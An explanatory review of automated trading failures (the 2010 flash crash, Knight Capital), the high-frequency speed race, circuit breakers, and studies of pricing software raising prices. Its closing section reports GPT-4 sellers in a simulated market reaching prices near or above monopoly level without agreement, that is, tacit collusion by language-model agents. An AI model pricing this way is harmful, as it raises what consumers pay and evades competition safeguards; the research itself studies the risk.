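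Kirilenko and colleagues had data only on completed trades, so they could not see orders that were placed and then cancelled. CME Group, which ran the exchange, could see them, and in May 2010 it told a congressional subcommittee that it had found "no evidence of improper trading activity". In April 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept. According to the CFTC's complaint, he ran a program for over two hours on 6 May 2010 that kept several large sell orders just above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved. At times these orders were worth about $200 million and made up a fifth or more of all visible sell orders. Spoofing works well on software because a program that estimates supply from the order book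 cannot easily tell a false order from a real one.

Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea did not establish how much his orders contributed to the crash. He switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used it on many other days without a crash. His orders may have made an unsettled market look worse than it was and discouraged buyers, but it is hard to believe that they alone explain the next five minutes. CME Group (2015) responded to the charges by repeating that the futures market had not caused the crash and adding that the regulators had agreed. The claim that they agreed is hard to reconcile with their joint report, which begins its explanation with a sale of futures.

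### Knight Capital, a failure inside one firm

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes, and no loop between rivals was needed. The New York Stock Exchange was introducing a new service for small investors' orders that morning. Knight had updated its order router, the software that cuts a customer's order into pieces and sends them to exchanges. The SEC's order against the firm in 2013 explains what went wrong:

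1. Knight's new code reused a flag that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. The firm had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it in the software.
2. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. There the flag still started Power Peg.
3. Power Peg had once stopped when the pieces added up to the customer's full order. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere, so the old function now kept sending orders indefinitely.
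4. Staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly. Power Peg then started on those as well.

The router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

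Other firms' programs traded with Knight, and some presumably profited, but Knight's losses did not depend on those programs responding to one another. The firm lost roughly $10 million a minute while the router ran, so the total loss was close to that rate multiplied by the time taken to stop it. A limit on its total position, which Knight could have set itself, would have halted the router in the first minutes. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, firms' own limits mostly worked, and this contributed to the crash. A regulator who wants to prevent another Knight can inspect firms one at a time, but such inspections would not have revealed how the firms of 2010 would act together.

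### 18,520 crashes and spikes

Both disasters lasted long enough for people to notice them. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) looked for events that were over before anyone could react. They searched American share prices between 2006 and 2011, using data from Nanex, whose founder co-wrote the paper. To count as a crash, a price had to tick down at least ten times without ticking up and fall by more than 0.8%, all in under 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same movement upwards. They found 18,520 events, an average of at least a dozen per trading day. Two of their examples lasted 25 milliseconds each.

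They then asked whether short events differed in kind from longer ones. Large price moves often follow a power law, in which doubling the size of a move always divides the number of such moves by the same factor. This pattern fitted events longer than a second very well, but it broke down when the researchers included crashes shorter than around 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than around 950 milliseconds.

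Johnson and colleagues linked these times to the limits of human attention. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise her king is in checkmate, and most people need about a second to notice a signal and act on it. In their interpretation, the market shifts below those durations from a mixed phase of people and machines to one in which only machines set prices. They suggested that people respond sooner to crashes than to spikes because most investors own shares and see a fall as a danger.

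Their model explains why a market of machines might jump about more. It contains N traders, each with a few strategies for predicting the next price move from the last m moves. Each trader uses whichever of its strategies has done best lately. The number of distinct strategies is 2^(m+1), and what matters is the ratio of strategies to traders:

η = 2^(m+1) / N

If the model has 100 traders who look back over eight moves, there are 512 strategies, and η, the ratio of strategies to traders, is about 5. Few traders share a strategy, so their purchases and sales largely cancel out, and the typical fluctuation is about 9 units. If they look back over only three moves, there are 16 strategies and η is 0.16. About six traders then crowd into each strategy and buy or sell together without having arranged it, and the typical fluctuation is between 14 and 20 units. Adding traders widens the difference,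 because fluctuations grow roughly in proportion to the number of traders in the crowded market but only to its square root in the diverse one.

Johnson and colleagues argued that very fast programs must be simple and have short memories, so they will crowd into the same strategies, whereas people bring variety and can override their software. The argument is plausible, but they did not observe any trader's strategy. They assumed how many strategies the real market contains, and the model's match to the data depends on that assumption. They proposed adding a few traders with contrary strategies as a cure, but did not test this on a real exchange.

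Some of the paper's other suggestions are weaker still. The ten shares with the most events all belonged to financial institutions, and the paper compared the events to the tiny cracks that appear in an aircraft's skin before a piece breaks off. But bank shares were extraordinarily volatile in 2008, so one would expect more sudden moves in them whatever the cause. A revised version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, and the idea of a "machine ecology" became much better known than the doubts about it. The paper acknowledged that other explanations might fit, and that deciding between them might take data on who made each trade.

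### One large order, or many programs?

The obvious alternative is that most of these events each came from a single order. Suppose a share last traded at $10.00, and there are orders to buy 100 shares at each cent from $9.99 down to $9.90. If somebody sends an order to sell 1,000 shares at any price, it fills at each price in turn from $9.99 down to $9.90. The record shows ten downward ticks and a fall of 1% within a few milliseconds, which meets the definition of a crash, although no program has responded to any other.

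A German group of physicists studied 2007 and 2008 and found that a large market order of this sort had triggered 60% of the events. Luca Henrichs and two colleagues report that figure in a later paper from the same group. They define a "large" order by how far it moves the quoted price, so it may involve few shares.

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blamed the crashes on market rules, especially those allowing intermarket sweep orders. Regulation NMS protects the best quote on each exchange but not the orders behind it. A trader who sends a sweep order promises to send separate orders to the best quotes elsewhere, so the exchange that receives it can fill it at worse and worse prices without checking other exchanges. Better prices may still be available behind the best quote on another exchange. On this account, the crashes result from how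 the rules divided up the market, and a different rule could prevent many of them without changing anyone's algorithm.

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, compared the earlier results for 2007 and 2008 with 100 heavily traded shares in each of 2014 and 2021. Programs had almost completely replaced human traders by the end of the period, so if an all-machine market were fundamentally different, the later years should look different. The patterns were much the same. In 40% to 62% of events, depending on the year and direction, a single change in the quoted price exceeded 0.5%, most of the way to the 0.8% threshold. The largest jumps tended to go with small trading volumes, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened before an event began. Most events came just after the market opened at 9:30 or just after it closed at 4:00, when the order book is filling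 up or emptying.

Henrichs and colleagues concluded from this that the usual cause is a brief gap in the order book. Traders cancel their orders, and the next market order fills at a price beyond the gap. They consider it unimportant whether the traders are people or programs, since both can cancel. The short, isolated events seemed to them to result from missing liquidity rather than from programs reacting to one another.

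The count rose from 526 events in 2014 to 1,461 in 2021. This is weaker evidence of growing instability than it may appear. On 28 January 2021 alone there were 492 events, 444 of them in American Airlines, during a wave of buying that forced traders who had bet against certain shares to buy them back. The two samples also had only 81 companies in common.

Their results weaken the crowding explanation but do not rule it out. The 2007 and 2008 data recorded time only to the second, so they could not show whether anything changes at 650 milliseconds. The researchers also lacked full order books and inferred the cancellations from other signs. If many programs cancel at the same instant because they read the same signal, that is still crowding, but by buyers leaving instead of sellers arriving. The newer evidence clearly contradicts the idea that machines crash a price and instantly restore it.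 After most events, the price at first stayed at its extreme, and it took another 50 to 100 trades to determine whether it would recover almost fully or only in part.

If fast traders regularly caused sudden price moves, we would expect them to trade in the same direction as the price during those moves. Brogaard and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, tested this with Nasdaq data from 2008 and 2009 that marked which trades involved high-frequency firms. They studied the most extreme 0.1% of price changes over ten-second intervals, which were longer events than those Johnson and colleagues studied. On average, the high-frequency firms traded against the move, buying when prices fell and selling when they rose, and there was little evidence that they had started it.

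That held when a single share moved, but when several shares made extreme moves at the same time, the firms took more liquidity than they supplied. The most likely reason, also visible in the E-mini accounts of 6 May, is that these firms have little capital. Such a firm can buy one falling share and wait for it to recover, but if everything is falling it soon reaches its limit and has to sell.

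## Attempts to slow machine trading, from 2010

High-frequency firms spent heavily on speed both before and after the crash of May 2010. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) lists microwave links between cities, cables under the oceans, algorithms built into hardware, and property next to exchanges and even on their roofs. Within about a decade, firms went from competing over thousandths of a second to competing over millionths and even billionths. Yet if every firm speeds up by the same amount, none gains on the others. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed the race on exchanges handling orders one at a time as they arrive, a rule that dates from human trading floors.

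### A race to hit an outdated price

Suppose five equally fast firms trade a share, and one of them, acting as market maker, offers 1,000 shares at $10.01. The index future then jumps in Chicago, and all five programs calculate that the share is now worth $10.05. The market maker sends a message cancelling its offer, while the other four send orders to buy. The exchange processes the messages one at a time, and the cancellation has a one in five chance of being first. If it isn't, a rival buys the shares for $40 less than they are worth.

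Each rival therefore makes $8 per race on average, and the market maker loses $32, even though they all have the same information. The market maker treats the loss as a cost of posting offers and recovers it from all its customers by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices.

Suppose there are 1,000 such races a day, and a link that saves a few microseconds (millionths of a second) costs $5,000 a day. The first rival to rent it wins every race and makes $40,000 a day before rent instead of $8,000, so the others rent it too. Once all five have it, each again comes first in one race out of five, but each rival's daily profit has dropped from $8,000 to $3,000. A rival that gave up the link would save $5,000 a day but lose $8,000. The market maker also keeps paying, because without the link it would lose $40 in every race instead of in four out of five.

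Budish and colleagues looked for signs of this in arbitrage between the E-mini future and SPY. Competition cut the median duration of an opportunity from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the typical profit per opportunity hardly changed. They estimated that this arbitrage was worth about $75 million a year. It is hard to see what an investor gains when prices adjust 90 milliseconds sooner, though defenders of fast trading can cite the quicker adjustment as a benefit.

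### What the races cost investors

Ordinary market data record completed trades but not failed attempts. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority therefore obtained all of the roughly 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange about shares in 350 large companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015. Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same price in the same share, at least one succeeded and one failed, and the second message came too soon to be a reaction to the first. The cut-off varied with the exchange's response time but never exceeded 500 microseconds.

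Among the 100 largest companies, there were an average of 537 races a day in each company's shares, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the first losing message reached the exchange before the first winning one, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. The races took up 0.043 seconds of the day for an average share in this group but accounted for 22% of trading volume. Six firms won 82% of the races.

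An average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races showed a loss one second later. Spread over all other trading, the races cost roughly 0.005% of the amount traded, or 50p on a £10,000 purchase. Since investors were paying only about 0.03% in total for liquidity, the researchers estimated that eliminating the races would cut that cost by 17%. They estimated that the races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion in share markets worldwide.

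The British figures are strong evidence because they come from nearly complete records. The global figure is much less certain because it is extrapolated from one exchange in 2015, and it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined. Budish also helped invent the remedy whose benefits the paper estimates. But the paper doesn't exaggerate the harm to ordinary savers. It accepts that electronic trading has made markets cheaper overall and concludes that households don't need to worry about this cost when planning their savings.

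### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then fills them all at a single price. In the example above, the market maker could cancel at any time before the auction closed. If it did not, the four rivals would have to outbid one another, raising the price to about $10.05. A lead of 10 microseconds would help only if the news came in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which would happen about one time in 10,000.

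In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues argued that batching would also deepen the order book and so make mini flash crashes less likely. *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015), a theoretical study of supply and demand, disputes this. In its model, short batches reduce the price impact only of orders smaller than the volume that normally trades in one interval, so an exchange would have to hold auctions about once an hour to make prices much more stable. The large sale of 6 May 2010 suggests why. Spread over 20 minutes, its 75,000 contracts would have come to about six per tenth of a second. No single auction would have looked unusual, but the market would still have run short of buyers. So although batching looks like a good remedy for the speed race, it would probably do little to prevent crashes.

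The auction also has drawbacks. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) points out that everyone has to wait for it, including traders who lose money by waiting, and that they cannot be sure their orders will be filled. Even a tenth of a second may matter to a firm that has just sold a future and needs to buy the shares, though it makes no difference to a pension saver.

According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), no major exchange had adopted the proposal to replace continuous trading with batch auctions. The firms that win the races and the businesses that sell them speed have good reason to oppose it. In Europe, batch auctions run alongside continuous trading. Data published by the EU's securities regulator in April 2026 showed that the auctions gained business between 2022 and 2025 while ordinary continuous trading declined. This is only weak evidence that traders want to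 escape the race. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the auctions had grown earlier, after the EU capped "dark" trading, in which orders stay hidden until they trade. The auctions also set their prices within the best buying and selling prices on the continuous market, so they still depend on it.

A speed bump is a simpler change. The American exchange IEX holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds. It uses this delay to protect a type of order that it reprices itself. IEX's computers receive other exchanges' prices without the delay, so they can update these orders before a fast trader can trade at the old price. The delay alone would not change which trader gets there first, because a cancellation waits as long as an order to buy.

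An exchange could instead delay only the orders that would trade against existing offers, which would give all market makers time to cancel. But market makers could then advertise attractive prices and withdraw them whenever somebody tried to trade. Aquilina and colleagues list five speed bumps proposed between 2015 and 2019 and find no broad agreement among regulators about what to do.

### When to halt the whole market

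Circuit breakers are meant for crashes. After the 1987 crash, the Brady task force concluded that it was "far better to design and implement coherent, coordinated circuit breaker mechanisms in advance" than to wait for the market to break down. People cannot judge each trade as it happens, but a committee can spend months deciding how far prices should fall before trading stops, and software can then apply that decision within a second. The halt also gives people time to think. According to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*, one stated aim of the first rules was an "enhanced opportunity to assess information".

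Choosing the threshold proved difficult. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), which American exchanges prepared with the industry's own regulator, traces how it changed:

- In 1988, a fall of 250 points in the Dow stopped trading for an hour. That was then a 12% fall, but the same number of points became a smaller percentage as the index rose.
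- On 27 October 1997, the Dow reached a newer threshold of 350 points after falling only 4.5%. When trading resumed half an hour later, the index quickly dropped to the second threshold of 550 points, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff found little evidence that liquidity had been short enough to justify a halt.
- In 1998, the exchanges switched to percentages and set the first threshold at 10%. On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell slightly less than that. The rule would not have stopped trading anyway, because it did not allow a 10% halt after 2:30 p.m. and the steep fall began at 2:32.

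The exchanges rewrote the rules in 2012, and the new thresholds later became permanent. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in all American shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute halt. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards, but a fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day.

### Price bands and 24 August 2015

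A market-wide halt does not protect a single share that collapses while the rest of the market holds up. After May 2010, regulators banned stub quotes and introduced pauses for individual shares, which they later replaced with price bands that would have prevented anyone from selling Accenture for a cent. For most large companies, the band normally extends 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42. If the best quote stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, all exchanges stop trading the share for at least five minutes.

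On Monday 24 August 2015, the bands interfered with the pricing of exchange-traded funds. SPY opened 5.2% below Friday's close, was down 7.8% by 9:35 and had risen back above its opening price by 9:40, according to an SEC staff note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Many other funds fell much further. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported that nearly half of the securities that funds held had not begun trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened that morning. Arbitrageurs therefore had to guess what many funds were worth.

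As the funds' prices dropped, the bands stopped trading in them too. There were 1,278 halts, 1,058 of them in 327 funds and similar products. An arbitrageur who bought a cheap fund might have to wait several minutes to sell it, without knowing the price at which trading would resume. Because the bands also limited rises, they halted some funds during the recovery. WisdomTree's *ETFs* (2016) argued that the number of halts caused confusion and prolonged the volatility, which eased after about an hour.

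WisdomTree sells exchange-traded funds, so it had an interest in blaming the trading rules. The halts were also only part of the cause. The price of a large fund that tracks Nasdaq companies swung widely even though all Nasdaq shares had opened on time. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attributed the pauses to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of liquidity. Most likely, buyers were already scarce and the halts gave the remaining ones another reason to stay away. The price bands applied to each security separately, although a fund's price depends on all the shares it holds.

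Exchanges later changed how they reopened funds. By March 2020, NYSE Arca and Cboe had begun limiting how far a fund's price could move in a reopening auction and extending the auction if the price would otherwise fall outside the limit. Nasdaq had not yet done so. The MWCB Working Group found that funds without these limits were more likely to hit a price band again within 30 minutes of a market-wide halt. The comparison is imperfect because the exchanges list different funds, but it suggests the change helped. Nasdaq has since adopted it.

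### Four halts in March 2020

As the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold four times in eight trading days.

| Date | Trading stopped | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Each time, exchanges promptly halted trading in more than 9,000 securities, and every company in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. Staff at the Chicago futures exchange still stopped trading by hand. They joined a conference call before each halt and acted when they heard that the index had reached the threshold. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in total during these delays over the four days.

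The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Prices became steadier after trading resumed, but violent price swings often subside without a halt. The group's advisers came from trading firms and banks, including Citadel Securities, Virtu and Morgan Stanley, so the review was not independent of the industry.

Critics worry about a "magnet effect", in which the prospect of a halt speeds up the fall it is meant to stop. If traders expect trading to halt once the market has fallen 7%, they may rush to sell at 6%, which makes a halt more likely. A committee that advised the SEC in 2016 cited evidence from China, where a 7% fall closed the market for the day and selling had intensified as prices approached that level. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that the American falls of March 2020 also appeared to accelerate as they neared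 the threshold.

WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found in detailed trading records that traders instead tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group added that on 11 March the index fell 6.07% and then recovered without reaching 7%. It also argued that the market's level was not tied to the threshold, because the market fell further after each halt. That argument is weak, because what happens after a halt cannot show whether traders rushed to sell before it.

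Three of the four halts are poor tests of the magnet effect. They came within six minutes of the opening, after futures had dropped to their 5% limit overnight. On 16 March, regular trading lasted only one second before the halt, so traders had almost no time to rush to sell. Prices fell gradually only on 18 March, over about two hours, and one day cannot settle the matter. WFE's evidence is more direct than price movements, so the case for a strong magnet effect before a 15-minute halt looks weak. Nobody has yet seen what American traders would do as the market neared a 20% fall. They would have more reason to sell early then, because they might not be able to trade again until the following day.

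### Kill functions, and the failures nobody planned for

A kill function cancels all of a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have one since 2018, and exchanges must also be able to cancel and block their members' orders. In the United States, the SEC's Market Access Rule requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's router failed in 2012, and the SEC later found that Knight's controls had not complied with it.

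A kill function limits further losses but cannot reverse completed trades. A person or program also has to decide to use it, and Knight's staff spent most of their 45 minutes looking for the fault. If many firms use theirs at once, buy orders disappear from the whole market, much as they did in May 2010.

Committees tend to write such rules after a failure. The task force that reviewed the March 2020 halts chose not to recommend any change "not rooted in a noted deficiency", because changes can have unintended effects. This caution is sensible, but it means the rules mostly cover failures that have already happened. The price bands in place in 2015 could stop a share from trading at a penny, but they were badly suited to a morning when hundreds of funds and the shares they held stopped trading at different times.

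The exchanges have tried to find such problems sooner. SEC filings from 2022 describe the New York Stock Exchange's duty to take part in all industry-wide tests of the market-wide halts and, with the other exchanges, to send the regulator an analysis after each real halt. The hours before the market opens are still a weak point. Futures trade through the night, and since October 2020 their overnight price limit has been 7%, to match the first threshold for shares. But *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a list of proposed reforms from the trading firm Optiver, notes that the coordinated halts do not apply before the open, so the prices of related securities can diverge while one is at its limit and another is still trading.

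## Pricing software and collusion without agreement, from 2011

Circuit breakers and price bands respond to sudden price moves, so neither would catch a price that stays slightly too high for years. Buyers may not notice it either, because they never see what they would have paid with more competition. Pricing software has brought this problem to ordinary shops. The two Amazon sellers whose formulas pushed a textbook above $23 million in 2011 were among many who automated their prices. By 2015, more than a third of the vendors in a sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had done so.

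Economists worry mainly about tacit collusion, in which prices stay above the competitive level without any agreement between sellers. Members of an ordinary cartel have to talk, which can leave evidence. IBM's simulated sellers had earned 97% of monopoly profits without talking, but high profits alone were not enough to tell whether the programs had learned to act like a cartel or had learned badly.

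### Two sellers and a forced price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tried to tell these explanations apart. They simulated two sellers of similar products that each cost 1 to make. In every period, both sellers choose one of 15 prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. The share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

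The 1 at the end represents customers who buy nothing, and the 0.25 sets how readily customers switch to a cheaper seller. When both sellers charge about 1.47, neither can earn more by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92 for each.

Each seller uses a Q-learning program. A situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, so each program's table has 3,375 values to learn across 225 situations. The programs start by choosing prices at random and do so less often over time. They are given no information about demand and no instruction to cooperate, and they can communicate only through prices.

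To compare results, Calvano and colleagues measured how far profits had risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

With 100 potential customers, each seller earns 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. A seller that earns 32.03 makes 9.74 more than under competition, out of a possible 11.46, so Δ is 0.85. Δ averaged 0.85 over 1,000 runs of the main experiment, and it stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 when the researchers varied how fast the programs learned and how long they experimented. Δ was still 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four, although groups of four people almost never colluded in early laboratory experiments. Cutting one seller's costs to a quarter of the other's lowered Δ only to 0.71.

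Calvano and colleagues did not count high prices alone as collusion. Under the definition they adopted, each seller must also have a reason not to undercut the other, because the rival's response would cost it more than it gained. They tested this by letting a pair of programs settle and then interfering:

1. Suppose both programs have settled at 1.78. The researchers force one of them to charge less for a single period, and it wins customers from the other.
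2. In the next period the rival cuts its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. The first program is free to choose again and prices just above its rival on average.
3. Both prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods.

The forced cut typically lowered the seller's long-run profits by 3% to 4%, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both sellers' prices fell below the forced price. Calvano and colleagues argued that this further drop makes sense as punishment, whereas a system drifting back to its resting point would not produce it. Prices also became much more competitive when the researchers reduced γ, the weight the programs gave to later rewards. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.35 reduced Δ to 0.16. This fits their account, since the threat of later losses should not restrain a seller that gives little weight to later profits.

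### Punishment, or poor learning?

A Q-learning program updates only its estimate of what the price it has just charged will earn. If it tries a low price while its rival is also charging little, it earns a poor return and may rarely try that price again. It then keeps its price high because it has misjudged what the low price would earn, without any threat of retaliation. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes tested programs that consider only immediate profit and found that prices became competitive if the programs also calculated what every other price would have earned. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues replied that these programs explored mechanically, and that programs that explore at random learn genuine collusion.

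In the most thorough test so far, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market. They reproduced the main result, with prices averaging 1.775 (a Δ of about 0.86 by the demand formula) and the forced price cut proving unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then switched learning off and looked at what else the programs would do.

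When they forced one seller to raise its price, the rival cut its own price in 960 pairs, much as it did after an undercut. They also matched each program with a scripted rival that kept its price high until it was undercut, then charged the competitive price permanently. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut this rival and lost the high price for good. In 914 pairs, all 225 possible starting situations led back to the same price or cycle of prices. On this account, the pair returns to its usual pricing whether a seller's price is pushed up or down.

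The most damaging result comes from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who calculated the best possible series of prices against each rival's fixed strategy and found that a seller could have earned 17.5% more on average. Calvano and colleagues had estimated the average loss from imperfect strategies at only 0.2%, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this figure covered only one-step changes. If they are right, the programs' responses make a single price cut unprofitable but not a well-planned series of cuts. The programs keep prices high because they stop experimenting before trying the series that would earn more.

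The other tests are less conclusive. A strategy that punishes any departure from the agreed price could also respond to a price rise, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge. Calvano and colleagues had already found that most pairs return from every starting point, and took this as evidence of robust cooperation. The 17.5% figure needs some caution, because a real competitor could not read its rival's table of values. It fell to 10.4% in five pairs trained until their strategies stopped changing, as in the original experiment. Even so, 10.4% is a lot of profit to forgo under a supposedly effective threat, and the case for calling the behaviour punishment looks considerably weaker than it did in 2020.

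Buyers pay the same high price on either account, but the choice of remedy may depend on which is right. A strategy that a program learned for itself should also work against a new rival. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different pairs without letting them learn further, 80% of the price increase disappeared. In a similar, earlier test by Calvano and colleagues, the programs kept learning. Δ dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20 but then rose quickly, and the programs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time. An authority could therefore lower prices by making sellers change their software, but the effect might not last if the new programs kept learning.

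### Ninety-seven years of hourly prices

With middling settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle. A seller that changed its price every hour would take 97 years to get that far. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), which replicated the experiment, adds that unlimited experimentation would be so costly that a real firm would often go bankrupt or replace its managers.

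Calvano and colleagues had several answers to this. Profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and a firm could train its software in a simulation, where a whole run takes seconds. But the results with new partners weaken the simulation argument, because a program trained against one rival has learned little that helps it collude with another. Faster learning methods are a better answer. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), more advanced algorithms in the same simulated market learned collusive prices much sooner in some runs, with each program responding optimally to the other.

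The number of available prices also affects how far prices rise. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained sellers for two million periods in each case and found that average prices were 64% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level with 15 available prices, but only 23% with 200. Calvano and colleagues reported a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices. The results differ partly because one study measured prices and the other profits, and the length of training may also contribute. Real shops can choose among thousands of prices, so the 85% from the main experiment is a poor guide to how much such programs would raise prices in practice.

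### Higher prices without collusion

Sellers' software can also raise prices when each seller acts only in its own interest. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) models firms that reprice at different speeds and use algorithms that respond to rivals' prices. A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

Suppose two shops sell similar lamps that cost them nothing. Each shop sells 84 lamps a day, minus 3 for every dollar of its own price, plus 2 for every dollar of the other's price. If both set their prices once a day at the same time, they settle at $21. Each then sells 63 lamps and earns $1,323 a day.

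Now shop B installs software that checks A's price every hour and charges whatever earns B the most. For these sales figures, that price is $14 plus a third of A's price. Shop A still sets its price once a day, but it has noticed how B responds.

- If A raised its price to $24 and B stayed at $21, A would sell 54 lamps and earn $1,296, which is $27 less than before.
- B's software does not stay at $21, because its best response to $24 is $22. A therefore sells 56 lamps and earns $1,344.
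- B sells 66 lamps at $22 and earns $1,452.

Both shops now charge more and earn more. B's software would charge $22 even if A had raised its price by mistake. It does not threaten A or give up any profit to keep prices high. A gains from raising its price only because it can count on B to raise its own price too, by a smaller amount.

A also has little reason to buy faster software. If both shops repriced every hour by the same kind of rule, they would return to $21 and A would lose $21 a day. High-frequency trading firms had to keep up with their rivals' speed, but A does better by staying slow. The difference in speed could therefore last a long time. In a 2019 draft, Brown and MacKay examined hourly prices of over-the-counter drugs at five large online retailers and found evidence that the retailers used different pricing technologies.

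*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), which MacKay co-wrote, treats this as a separate kind of harm to consumers that occurs in competitive markets. In the lamp example, a ban on collusion would change nothing, but a rule that made both shops set their prices at the same time would bring the price back to $21. One drawback of such a rule is that a shop with too much stock could no longer cut its price immediately.

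### Petrol stations in Germany

Simulations cannot show whether pricing software has raised prices in real markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. In an earlier version of the study, about 30% of stations each changed on several measures within a four-week period, mostly in mid-2017, and the researchers treated them as adopters.

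Assad and colleagues used adoption by a station's headquarters to predict adoption by the station itself, since a decision for the whole brand should depend less on local conditions. Comparing adopters directly with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software when a rival is about to close, for example, and its margin would then rise even without the software.

Assad and colleagues found in a 2021 draft that adopting pricing software raised margins only at stations with competitors. In their 2020 working paper, margins in places with two stations did not change when one adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. In the published version, they again found an increase only when both stations adopted it, but the 28% figure comes from the working paper. That figure is the increase in the margin, not the pump price, so if a station makes 8 cents a litre, the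 driver pays a little over 2 cents more per litre.

The result for monopolies is important because stations without competitors should also have benefited if the software raised margins simply by predicting demand better. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, concluded that adoption "may have softened competition", but the study does not show how. The lack of any change when only one station adopted fits poorly with the lamp example, in which a single fast seller is enough to raise both prices. But Brown and MacKay's model also allows both firms to use algorithms, so the German results do not prove that the stations' programs had learned to collude. The researchers also inferred from pricing behaviour which stations had adopted the software, and they could not inspect the programs.

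### Language models as sellers

A shop can use a language model to set prices without waiting years for it to learn, because the developer has already trained it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two sellers run by GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues had designed. In each of 300 periods, each model received recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous period. Its prompts left out the demand formula and the fact that its rival was a program.

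The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, both telling the model to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. In one, they also warned it not to "take actions which undermine profitability"; in the other, they added that lower prices usually bring more sales. The version about sales led to an average price of 1.69 and a Δ of about 0.55. The version about profitability led to much higher prices, some of them above the monopoly level, and profits close to the maximum. Under either version, the model still answered correctly 20 times out of 20 when the researchers asked it directly about the effect of lower prices on sales.

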